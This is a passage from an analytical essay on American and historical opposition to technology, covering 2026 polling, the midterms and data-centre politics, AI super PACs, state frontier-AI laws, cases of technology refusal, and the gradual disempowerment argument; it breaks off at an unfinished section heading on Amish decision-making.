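Opposition to the pace of AI is about as broad. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Associated Press, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in the spring, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly.

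Many Americans share the fear that drives safety campaigners. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm than about this threat. Someone who mainly fears fraud or cyberattacks might be content with rules against misuse that don't restrict the training of more powerful models.

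The same poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. This is stronger evidence than worry alone, because the question included a trade-off. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

### How much AI matters when people vote

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collected several polls about the November election. Voters ranked AI well below household costs, but higher than senior congressional staffers had expected in the spring, when Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters.

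| Who answered | Question | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes) | Is it among the most important issues in your vote? | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Registered voters (Gallup, in EconoTimes) | Is it extremely important to your vote? | Data-centre construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |
| Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | Will it be among voters' top three issues? | AI and data centres, 6% | Cost of living, 93% |

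The first two questions let people pick as many issues as they liked, so 35% is a generous measure. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), where voters had to name a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and a war.

Even so, a politician has little to gain by ignoring data centres. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. Because so few voters would reward a politician for supporting data centres, opposing them is safe even if few people vote on the issue. By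 August, candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign and defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, beat Governor Greg Abbott, according to Ruddock, even though Abbott had introduced his own pauses on data centres.

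These results were good for critics of the industry, but they are poor evidence that AI was the deciding issue. In the survey by Kiley and colleagues, President Trump's approval had fallen to 30%, and 44% of voters considered their vote for Congress a vote against him. A Democrat who attacked data centres in those conditions would probably have done well campaigning on another issue. The ballot measures on data centres, which the industry lost almost everywhere, are better evidence because voters weren't choosing a party.

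Campaign spending is further evidence of this. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, formed two networks on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

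A national swing against Republicans explains that apparent defeat for AI money better than the candidates' views on AI do. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those who had help from the safety side.

Campaign spending had a better record in the primaries. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won theirs, and Public First had lost only one of the 11 races in which it backed candidates. But both networks presumably preferred candidates who were likely to win anyway. Public First's one loss was in the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written an AI safety law called the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Fortune (2026) puts the total from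 AI interests higher, at $27 million.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who promised on election night not to take cues from either company's side. The industry's money may have defeated an opponent, but it didn't replace him with an ally. The race doesn't show how many votes a candidate gains by supporting AI safety, because both leading candidates supported it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores, via The Intercept, as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the money had made AI more visible to voters.

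*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reported that the industry's super PACs had changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The movement against data centres now has allies in office, including Markey, the sponsor of the freeze resolution and now a senator. After the election, he said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Subpoenas can reveal what companies know about the risks of their models, but can't by themselves force companies to change anything.

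### Four tests of a safety-relevant constituency

A constituency can win elections without lowering the risk of catastrophe. Four tests help to tell whether its demands would:

- Does the demand touch the training or release of frontier models? A rule about where a building stands, or who gets credit for a script, may leave both alone.
- Can outsiders verify that companies have complied? If they can't, a company can promise anything.
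- Does the demand survive local concessions? If money or a better site would satisfy the group, the group will probably stop campaigning before it has changed the models.
- Does it move votes? If not, politicians can praise it and do nothing.

| Group | Touches training or release? | Verifiable? | Survives local concessions? | Moves votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre opponents | Indirectly, through computing power | Yes, buildings are easy to see | Often not | Yes, in local ballots |
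| Unions and artists | Seldom | Partly, through contracts and disclosure | Often not | Unclear on AI |
| Faith groups | In general terms | Not until someone writes rules | Yes | Untested |
| PauseAI and similar groups | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not shown so far |

Data-centre opponents have the votes, but blocking construction constrains frontier models only by making computing power scarcer, and so far the effect is small. A politician could join their cause to AI safety by making new construction depend on safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill in March 2026 that would halt new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards. Such a bill would constrain the technology more than any zoning rule, but it would also give companies that can build abroad another reason to do so.

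Unions and artists mostly ask for control over how AI affects their own work. The screenwriters' contract is enforceable and valuable to them, but it binds studios and does not limit which models AI laboratories train. A demand that companies get consent for all training data would come closer to restricting frontier training, though a company with enough money could meet it by buying licences.

#### Faith groups and the encyclical

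The most prominent statement from religious critics of AI is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a teaching letter to the whole Church issued in May 2026. According to Newsweek, it is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October the pope told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He said that many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

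No utility discount will satisfy this kind of objection, so faith groups do well on the third test. Unlike most AI campaigners, they also have regular contact with people of both parties and in nearly every country. Their weakness is that principles don't specify what a law should say. The American bishops' 1983 letter mattered politically because it endorsed a specific policy already before Congress. Bishops or other religious leaders could help an AI bill a great deal by endorsing it, but believers often disagree with their clergy on politics, and nobody has yet measured whether the encyclical changed any votes.

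#### PauseAI and its neighbours

PauseAI wants to halt work on highly capable general AI until effective regulation is in place. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of its volunteers, Laiba Rehman, who suspended her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. ControlAI, a British group with related aims, lobbies politicians directly. By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

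These groups meet the first and third tests almost by definition. Verification is harder for them than it was for Forsberg. A frontier training run uses enormous numbers of chips in large buildings, which inspectors could find and count, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore need regular tightening. Their biggest problem is still winning votes. They can point to polls in which large majorities share their fears, but the issue of a pause has not yet decided an election.

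### Who was behind the state AI laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

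Refusers campaigned visibly for AI safety legislation in California, but mostly for a bill that failed. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report informed SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. Its sponsors included the youth-led advocacy group Encode, and Anthropic endorsed it before the signing. Experts and professional advocates shaped SB 53 more than any strike or boycott did, but the artists may have helped by making AI safety a cause that Newsom could not simply drop after his veto.

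In New York, the link between refusal and law is more personal, running through one legislator rather than a movement. Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, says he left the data company Palantir over its contract with the immigration authorities. The version of the act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law and removed the ban, which would have passed the first test most clearly.

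It is hard to tell whether local opposition to data centres influenced Illinois's SB 315 or merely coincided with it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill while towns across the state were fighting data centres, and seven of them voted against data-centre development that November. Public hostility makes it easier for legislators to vote for audits, but the bill's audits address concerns about AI models rather than the data centres the towns opposed.

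Refusers probably helped these laws more by defeating a federal attempt to block them. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Its opponents included musicians, unions, child-safety groups, attorneys general from both parties and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, home of the country-music industry, led the final push to remove it after abandoning a compromise that she thought left artists and children exposed. If the provision had survived, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have taken effect.

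### The case for and against a broad coalition

The 99–1 vote is the best recent argument for a broad coalition. Neither AI researchers nor the musicians could have produced it alone. The European coalition against GM food was similarly mixed, with farmers, consumer groups, environmentalists and religious organizations, and Harrison concludes from several such cases that diverse movements are more likely to succeed. Broad coalitions also reassure politicians that they won't be alone. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists met in Virginia to plan opposition to data centres and AI more generally.

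Some safety campaigners have tried to build a coalition around their own demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. Signers did not have to commit money or votes, but their range shows that the demand can draw support from both parties.

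Critics of broad coalitions worry that a governor who faces demands about electricity bills, artists' pay, children's chatbots and frontier AI training can grant the easiest one and claim that the government has acted. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that something similar happened to the nuclear freeze movement, as politicians adopted its language and turned support for a freeze into support for traditional arms control. Many of the marchers stopped protesting, and the government went ahead with the MX missile.

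They also worry that a coalition could turn AI safety into one party's cause. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The midterms could widen that gap, since Democrats won with attacks on data centres. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) reported in August that the opposition had led President Trump to defend the industry. If Republican voters come to see concern about AI as Democratic, safety laws will pass only where Democrats govern, and the next government could repeal them.

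So far, Republican and Democratic voters are only five points apart on whether AI is moving too fast, but 24 points apart on whether its risks are very serious. Campaigners who want Republican support would therefore do better to talk about pace and control than about how serious the risks are. How broad a coalition should be also depends on the task. A broad coalition is good at blocking something because its members need to agree only on what they oppose. A law on frontier training requires agreement on details that most of those members care little about, so a small group with technical advice is likely to write it better. The larger coalition can then defend the law against repeal.

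Some politicians already ask for more than local concessions. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Such a demand would meet the first test, and it is much closer than an indefinite halt to what most Americans told Quinnipiac they want.

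### Disruption and violence at the fringe

A movement can't control who acts in its name. PauseAI condemned the petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026, and acknowledged that the suspect had been a member of its public online forum. Earlier that month, someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack.

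Research on other movements suggests that violence usually loses them support. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States, found that counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Using rainfall to isolate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's murder in 1968, Wasow estimated that they moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a riot that broke out in Barcelona while a survey was under way. Support for the protest movement involved was about 12 points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it.

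Disruption without violence has more mixed effects. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that people who read about protesters blocking roads or damaging property identified less with them and supported their cause less. But a disruptive group can make a moderate one look more reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. In 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found this effect in two experiments in which 2,772 participants read about fictional groups within one movement. Support for the moderate group rose when another group used radical tactics, but not when that group only held radical views.

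The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older, more moderate organization.

The Swing riots are an exception, since violence in 1830 seems to have helped the parliamentary reformers. This may be because frightened voters in 1831 could vote for reform to prevent a revolution, whereas Richard Nixon offered frightened voters law and order in 1968. Today, a politician could easily exploit an attack on an AI executive by promising law and order, and few voters would think that regulating AI was the only way to restore calm.

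For AI groups, the practical question is whether the public can tell them apart. PauseAI might benefit from Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, because PauseAI's legal marches look mild by comparison. But a petrol bomb attack doesn't help PauseAI, especially if reporters can connect the suspect with its forum. No published survey isolates the effect of the April attacks, but YouGov found a month later that 71% of Americans still thought AI was moving too fast, so the attacks don't appear to have discredited that worry. They could still have made officials less willing to meet the organizations that express it.

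## When refusal changed a technology's course and when it was bypassed

Campaigners who win votes and laws may still only delay a technology. According to one long-standing argument, refusal always fails eventually because people who reject a useful technology lose to people who adopt it. If so, opponents of AI can influence when it arrives but can't prevent it.

### The case for inevitability

The political scientist Allan Dafoe bases the argument on military and economic competition. A state can reject a better weapon or a more productive kind of factory, but its rivals may then conquer it, outgrow it or frighten it into copying them. Eventually, most surviving states use the technology, whether or not their people wanted it. Milner and Solstad likewise argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds up adoption, because countries want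 to avoid attack or coercion.

This kind of selection is slow and uneven. Electricity strengthens an army partly by enriching the economy behind it, so a state that adopts it late may suffer no consequences for decades. Bendor and Shapiro argue that chance plays a larger part in war and international politics than in other areas of policy, so some late adopters may survive by luck. Dafoe accepts that over a few years, or within one country, social groups have considerable freedom to steer a technology.

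Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues more bluntly in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy and lead to further inventions. His examples of failed resistance include the Ottoman Empire, which he says had no printing press until 1727, and Tokugawa Japan, which he says shut out the world for almost 300 years. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build. Suleyman still wants governments to contain AI, and a reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* complained that his history undermines this appeal.

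### Ottoman printing and Japanese guns

Historians tell both stories differently. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, records that Jewish exiles from Spain were printing in Istanbul by the mid-1490s, and that an Armenian press opened there in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. In 1727 the sultan permitted printing specifically in Arabic script, by a convert to Islam named Ibrahim Müteferrika.

Older histories blame the delay on two sultans, who supposedly banned such printing on pain of death in 1485 and 1515. Nobody has found a copy of either decree. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars checked the books printed at Müteferrika's press for errors and revived the press after his death. The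 empire's chief religious authority did keep works of Islamic law and theology off the press, but this looks more like selective adoption than a ban.

Official permission to print changed little. Between 1727 and 1800, Istanbul produced only 24 titles in Arabic script, about 13,000 copies in total. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in their first five decades. Weak demand probably held Ottoman printing back more than any prohibition did.

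Japan's isolation was partial and lasted about 220 years, not 300. Its strictest limits on foreign contact date from the 1630s, and an American fleet arrived to end them in 1853. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki throughout. The Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* rejects the idea that Japan was ever uniquely closed.

Japanese historians dismiss the popular story that Japan gave up guns, which comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Enomoto gathers their evidence in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, for example, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. Villagers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, but they also had almost no wars to fight after 1638.

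Neither country is a good example of organized refusal that competition eventually overcame. Japan does fit Dafoe's argument in another way. Its rulers let their weapons fall behind while they had no serious rivals and modernized them quickly once Western warships appeared.

### Harrison's reply and estimates

Harrison's essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* is partly an answer to Suleyman. Harrison argues that even if every technology spreads eventually, refusal might delay it by a year, a decade or three centuries, and even a short delay could be vital if people used the time to make AI safer. Harrison also thinks Suleyman compares AI with the wrong technologies. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a few very rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Better comparisons would be technologies with similar backers,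 similar commercial and military value, and opponents with similar fears.

This is a sound objection to treating Suleyman's examples as a law of history, but AI is still hard to restrain because rich companies and rival governments are harder to stop than tinkerers.

Harrison picked cases that met these criteria and, after two to five hours' research on each, estimated the counterfactual influence of protest. The ranges, in percentage points, are:

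- 40 to 70 for particular British climate targets in 2019, after the Extinction Rebellion protests
- 30 to 60 for the cancellation of Harvard's balloon experiment, SCoPEx
- 30 to 50 for Europe's moratorium on GM crops
- 20 to 40 for Reagan's shift on nuclear weapons
- 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and the same for the cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering test
- 5 to 25 for the first national bans on CFCs
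- 5 to 15 for the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991, and the same for Kazakhstan's surrender of the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union
- 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons
- 1 to 10 for stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990

The highest figures are mostly for narrow outcomes that one institution could decide, and the lowest are for decisions about national arsenals and agreements between governments. This pattern is more believable than any single figure. Harrison calls the ranges confidence intervals but did not use a statistical method to produce them. Harrison also discloses having taken part in AI protests.

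The estimates don't show how likely a campaign is to succeed. An influence of 30 percentage points could mean that protest raised the chance of an outcome from 10% to 40%, or from 70% to 100%. At the low end of Harrison's range, Europe might have had a 70% chance of adopting its GM moratorium without protest.

SPICE shows how hard it is to assign credit. Its scientists postponed their test on 26 September 2011, and later that day the campaign group ETC published an open letter against it, which more than 50 organizations eventually signed. The letter can't have caused the postponement, though the team had expected opposition. When the project ended the following year, its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application.

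### The campaigns nobody remembers

Harrison looked for cases in which people had restrained a technology and protest might have helped, a method that favours famous successes. Suppose that, of 60 campaigns against important technologies, six famous ones each raised the chance of success by 25 percentage points and the other 54 raised it by one point each. The average influence is (6 × 25 + 54 × 1) / 60, or 3.4 points. Someone who studied only the famous six would overestimate this average about sevenfold.

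Chappidi and Singh used a broader list, a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. In 91 entries, or about 4%, they found that an organization had abandoned an AI system. Complaints or resistance from users, experts, campaigners and others contributed in about half of those cases. The 4% suggests that organizations usually keep even publicly criticized systems, but it isn't a success rate for refusal, because nobody counted how many of the other systems had organized opponents.

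Some systems that seem to be gone also come back or continue in another place or form. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta dropped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Counting cancellations would make all three look like victories, though only HireVue changed what its system did.

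### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden gave up nuclear weapons even though it could have built them. Its programme began in the 1940s and had the necessary technical capability by the late 1950s, when most Swedes supported the programme, as did leading members of the governing Social Democratic party.

Opposition grew inside and outside the party. The Social Democratic women's federation came out against the bomb in 1956, and the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs soon followed. Party leaders feared a split, and around 1960 they decided to postpone the decision while allowing research to continue. Public opinion turned against the bomb during the 1960s, and Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968, the year it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

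The government had other good reasons to stop. Nuclear weapons would have taken money from the welfare state and conventional forces, and a small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war instead of deterring one. Harrison gives protest a small share of the credit and admits to not having studied the case in detail. Protest probably mattered most around 1960, when it made approving the weapons immediately too risky for the party. The delay gave the other objections time to prevail.

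Sweden also fits poorly with a strict theory of selection. It survived without nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union, its most likely enemy, had them. Sweden may have counted on Western help in a war, which would have made refusal safer.

### Six conditions compared

The table compares Sweden with ten other cases on six conditions. A choke point is a place where a few people can stop a technology. A substitute is anything the other side could use or do instead without giving up too much. Elite allies are supporters with authority or prestige. The last row shows the scores for frontier AI.

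| Case | Choke point within refusers' reach | Substitute | Stage | Trigger event | Elite allies | Rivals who would continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | No, many workshops | Hand work, but dearer | Spreading | None | Few | Other mill owners | Suppressed |
| Threshing machines | No, thousands of farms | Hand threshing | In use | None | Some magistrates | Farmers elsewhere | Local delay |
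| Hollywood writers | Yes, one union's labour | Human writers | Early use | None | Well-known actors | Producers outside the deal | Conditions on use |
| Project Maven | Yes, but only at Google | Other business | Early use | News of the contract | Some senior researchers | Other contractors | Google left |
| CFC sprays | Yes, a few brands | Cheaper gases | Mature | Scientists' 1974 warning | Scientists, regulators | Few | Most US uses ended |
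| GM food in Europe | Yes, supermarkets and national vetoes | Ordinary crops | First sales | Mad cow disease, Dolly | Ministers, Green parties | American growers | Lasting regional limits |
| German reactors | Yes, through parliament | Coal, imports, renewables | Mature | Fukushima | Greens in government | France | Phase-out |
| Soviet tests in Kazakhstan | Yes, one site | Another test site | Mature | Radioactive leak | Kazakhstan's president | United States | Site closed |
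| SCoPEx | Yes, one flight | Other research | Before first test | None | Harvard's advisers | Start-ups | Cancelled |
| Swedish bomb | Yes, one party's decision | Conventional forces | Before first weapon | None | Leading Social Democrats | Soviet Union | Abandoned |
| Nuclear Freeze | No, two superpowers | None that both accepted | Mature | None | Members of Congress, bishops | Soviet Union | No freeze, perhaps earlier talks |
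| Frontier AI, 2026 | Only through governments | None for the companies | Wide use, still advancing | No disaster yet | Growing number | Other companies, China | Open |

Eleven cases are too few to test six conditions properly, and some entries are open to dispute. For instance, a parliament is always a choke point in theory, but German protesters needed decades to gain enough influence over theirs. A few comparisons are still informative.

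Access to a choke point best separates the successes from the failures. Refusers won something in all eight cases where they had access to one. Of the three cases where they didn't, the threshing riots probably held back the technology itself the most, and farmers there could easily return to hand work.

CFCs are the closest case to a controlled experiment on whether substitutes help refusal succeed. The same companies sold CFCs for spray cans and refrigerators, and the same scientists warned about both uses, but CFC use ended quickly only in spray cans, which had a cheap replacement.

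Sudden shocks seem to matter more as a technology gets older. Opponents stopped SCoPEx and the Swedish bomb without one, before either existed. In all three cases where opponents stopped a mature technology, a shock came first. A shock isn't enough by itself, since France kept its reactors after Fukushima. Germany's Green party doesn't fully explain why Germany gave up its reactors and France didn't, because Germany got only about a fifth of its electricity from them, compared with roughly three-quarters in France.

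People can usually refuse a technology locally even when rivals adopt it, but the rivals' choices determine how much the refusal changes elsewhere. Europeans kept GM crops out of most of their fields while Americans planted them. That was enough for Europeans who objected to having the crops nearby, but local refusal wouldn't be enough for someone who feared a technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe from any country.

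### How frontier AI scores

A few companies train the most capable models, and they buy most of their advanced chips from Nvidia, which depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. AI therefore has unusually narrow choke points. Governments can close them with export controls or licences, but refusers can't do so directly.

A school can replace AI with textbooks, but a frontier company has no substitute for its next model that would keep it in the lead. Harrison contrasts AI with CFCs on this point, because CFC makers eventually saw profit in the replacements.

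AI's stage of development is late for refusal in some respects but not in others. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated AI research and would have been more sensitive to criticism. Companies have since put AI into products that billions of people use. However, each new frontier model requires a new decision, and a government could refuse the next one without withdrawing the previous one.

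There has been no AI disaster comparable to Fukushima, which is a serious handicap for organized refusal if mature technologies change course only after a shock. The shock might not have to come from AI itself, since unrelated events helped turn Europeans against GM food.

AI refusers' greatest strength is their elite allies, who now include senators, state legislators and several of the field's most respected scientists. OpenAI's chief scientist has also called for mandatory safety rules. But competition between companies and between countries is the refusers' greatest weakness, because if one stops alone, the others can continue. Refusers therefore have their best chance of constraining frontier AI if they can persuade several governments to use the choke points together.

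### Whether refusers will still be needed

Strikes, boycotts and votes work because someone powerful needs the people taking part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually remove that need without any machine rebelling or seizing power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function.

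People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put household spending at about 70% of US economic output and labour's share of output at about 60%. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and so does the money people can withhold in a boycott. A boycott that stopped a tenth of all household spending would now remove about 7% of demand. If households accounted for only 20% of spending, because businesses run by AI bought mostly from one another, it would remove 2%.

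States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats too many people risks losing their loyalty. Automated forces would be less likely to refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues compare states in this position with those that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

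Culture has depended on people too. A song, a custom or an ideology disappears if nobody repeats it, so people can end a harmful practice by abandoning it. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could continue such a practice without people. As more conversation and entertainment passed through AI, people would also give up more by avoiding it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that fixing a problem in one area may weaken another. A government could tax AI companies and pay an income to people without jobs, but those people would then depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. This extends Dafoe's argument about which technologies are chosen to the role people have in running them.

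Of the five levers, labour would weaken first and custom soon after. People might keep the formal right to vote while politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret the laws. Sites could remain a lever for longer, since computers will always need land and power, but a state that no longer needed its residents could overrule them.

#### Replies to the argument

By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organizations will adopt AI over decades, as they did electricity, and employ more and more people to direct and supervise it. Workers would then keep much of their leverage in new jobs. This argument depends on adoption being slow and on people remaining better at some work. It would fail if AI systems also became better and cheaper than people at supervision.

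Another reply is that people could use AI to defend themselves. A loyal assistant could warn its owner about a bad law, read the small print and help organize a strike. Kulveit and colleagues answer that obedient AI isn't enough, because companies and ministries would have loyal systems too. Theirs would probably be more powerful, since they could pay for more computing.

Critics can also point to people who have influence without working. Pensioners are a formidable voting group in most democracies, and Norway remained democratic after it discovered oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian over the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it did, but only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had controlled. Norway's example suggests that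 strong institutions can survive if they exist before the oil money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it is a weak test of whether people keep their influence when their work is no longer needed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence but doesn't estimate how fast. It proposes measuring the loss, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Until someone does this, the claim that refusal is losing its power is best supported for jobs that AI already does well.

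If the claim is right, refusers face a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive. With AI, the refusers could also be weaker by then.

### What a delay is worth

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

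A delay of two or three weeks at one company therefore delayed the world by about one day, because other companies carried on and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. At that rate, a single company would have to wait 14 to 21 months to delay the world by 30 days, and probably longer, since each week of waiting would have less effect as the company fell behind. If every frontier developer stopped for six weeks, the worldwide delay would be much closer to six weeks. Anthropic's managers also chose the delay themselves, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders can force a company to do.

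Even a few days of delay could be valuable under some assumptions. Suppose a year of extra preparation would cut the risk of human extinction from 10% to 8%, and each day contributes equally. Three days would then cut the risk by about 0.016 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving roughly 1.3 million lives in a population of eight billion. Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. About 170,000 people die each day, so if advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, waiting three days would mean about 5,000 more deaths. The first figure is much larger, but it depends entirely on the guess that a year of preparation would lower the risk by two points.

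Critics of pauses doubt that guess. Chips accumulate while training stops, so developers may catch up quickly when it resumes, and a less careful competitor may use the time to take the lead. Supporters reply that laws and safety methods need time that companies won't otherwise give them. Illinois's audits of frontier developers, for example, don't begin until 2028. A year's delay could affect whether a dangerous model appears before then, while a three-day delay would make almost no difference.

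## Communities that adopt technology selectively

Few groups can delay a frontier model even by a few days, but any group can decide how much of a technology to allow into its own homes and workplaces. The Old Order Amish and the Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, have each made such decisions as a community for generations, and both are now making them about AI. Neither is trying to change what AI companies build.

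### How an Amish church decides

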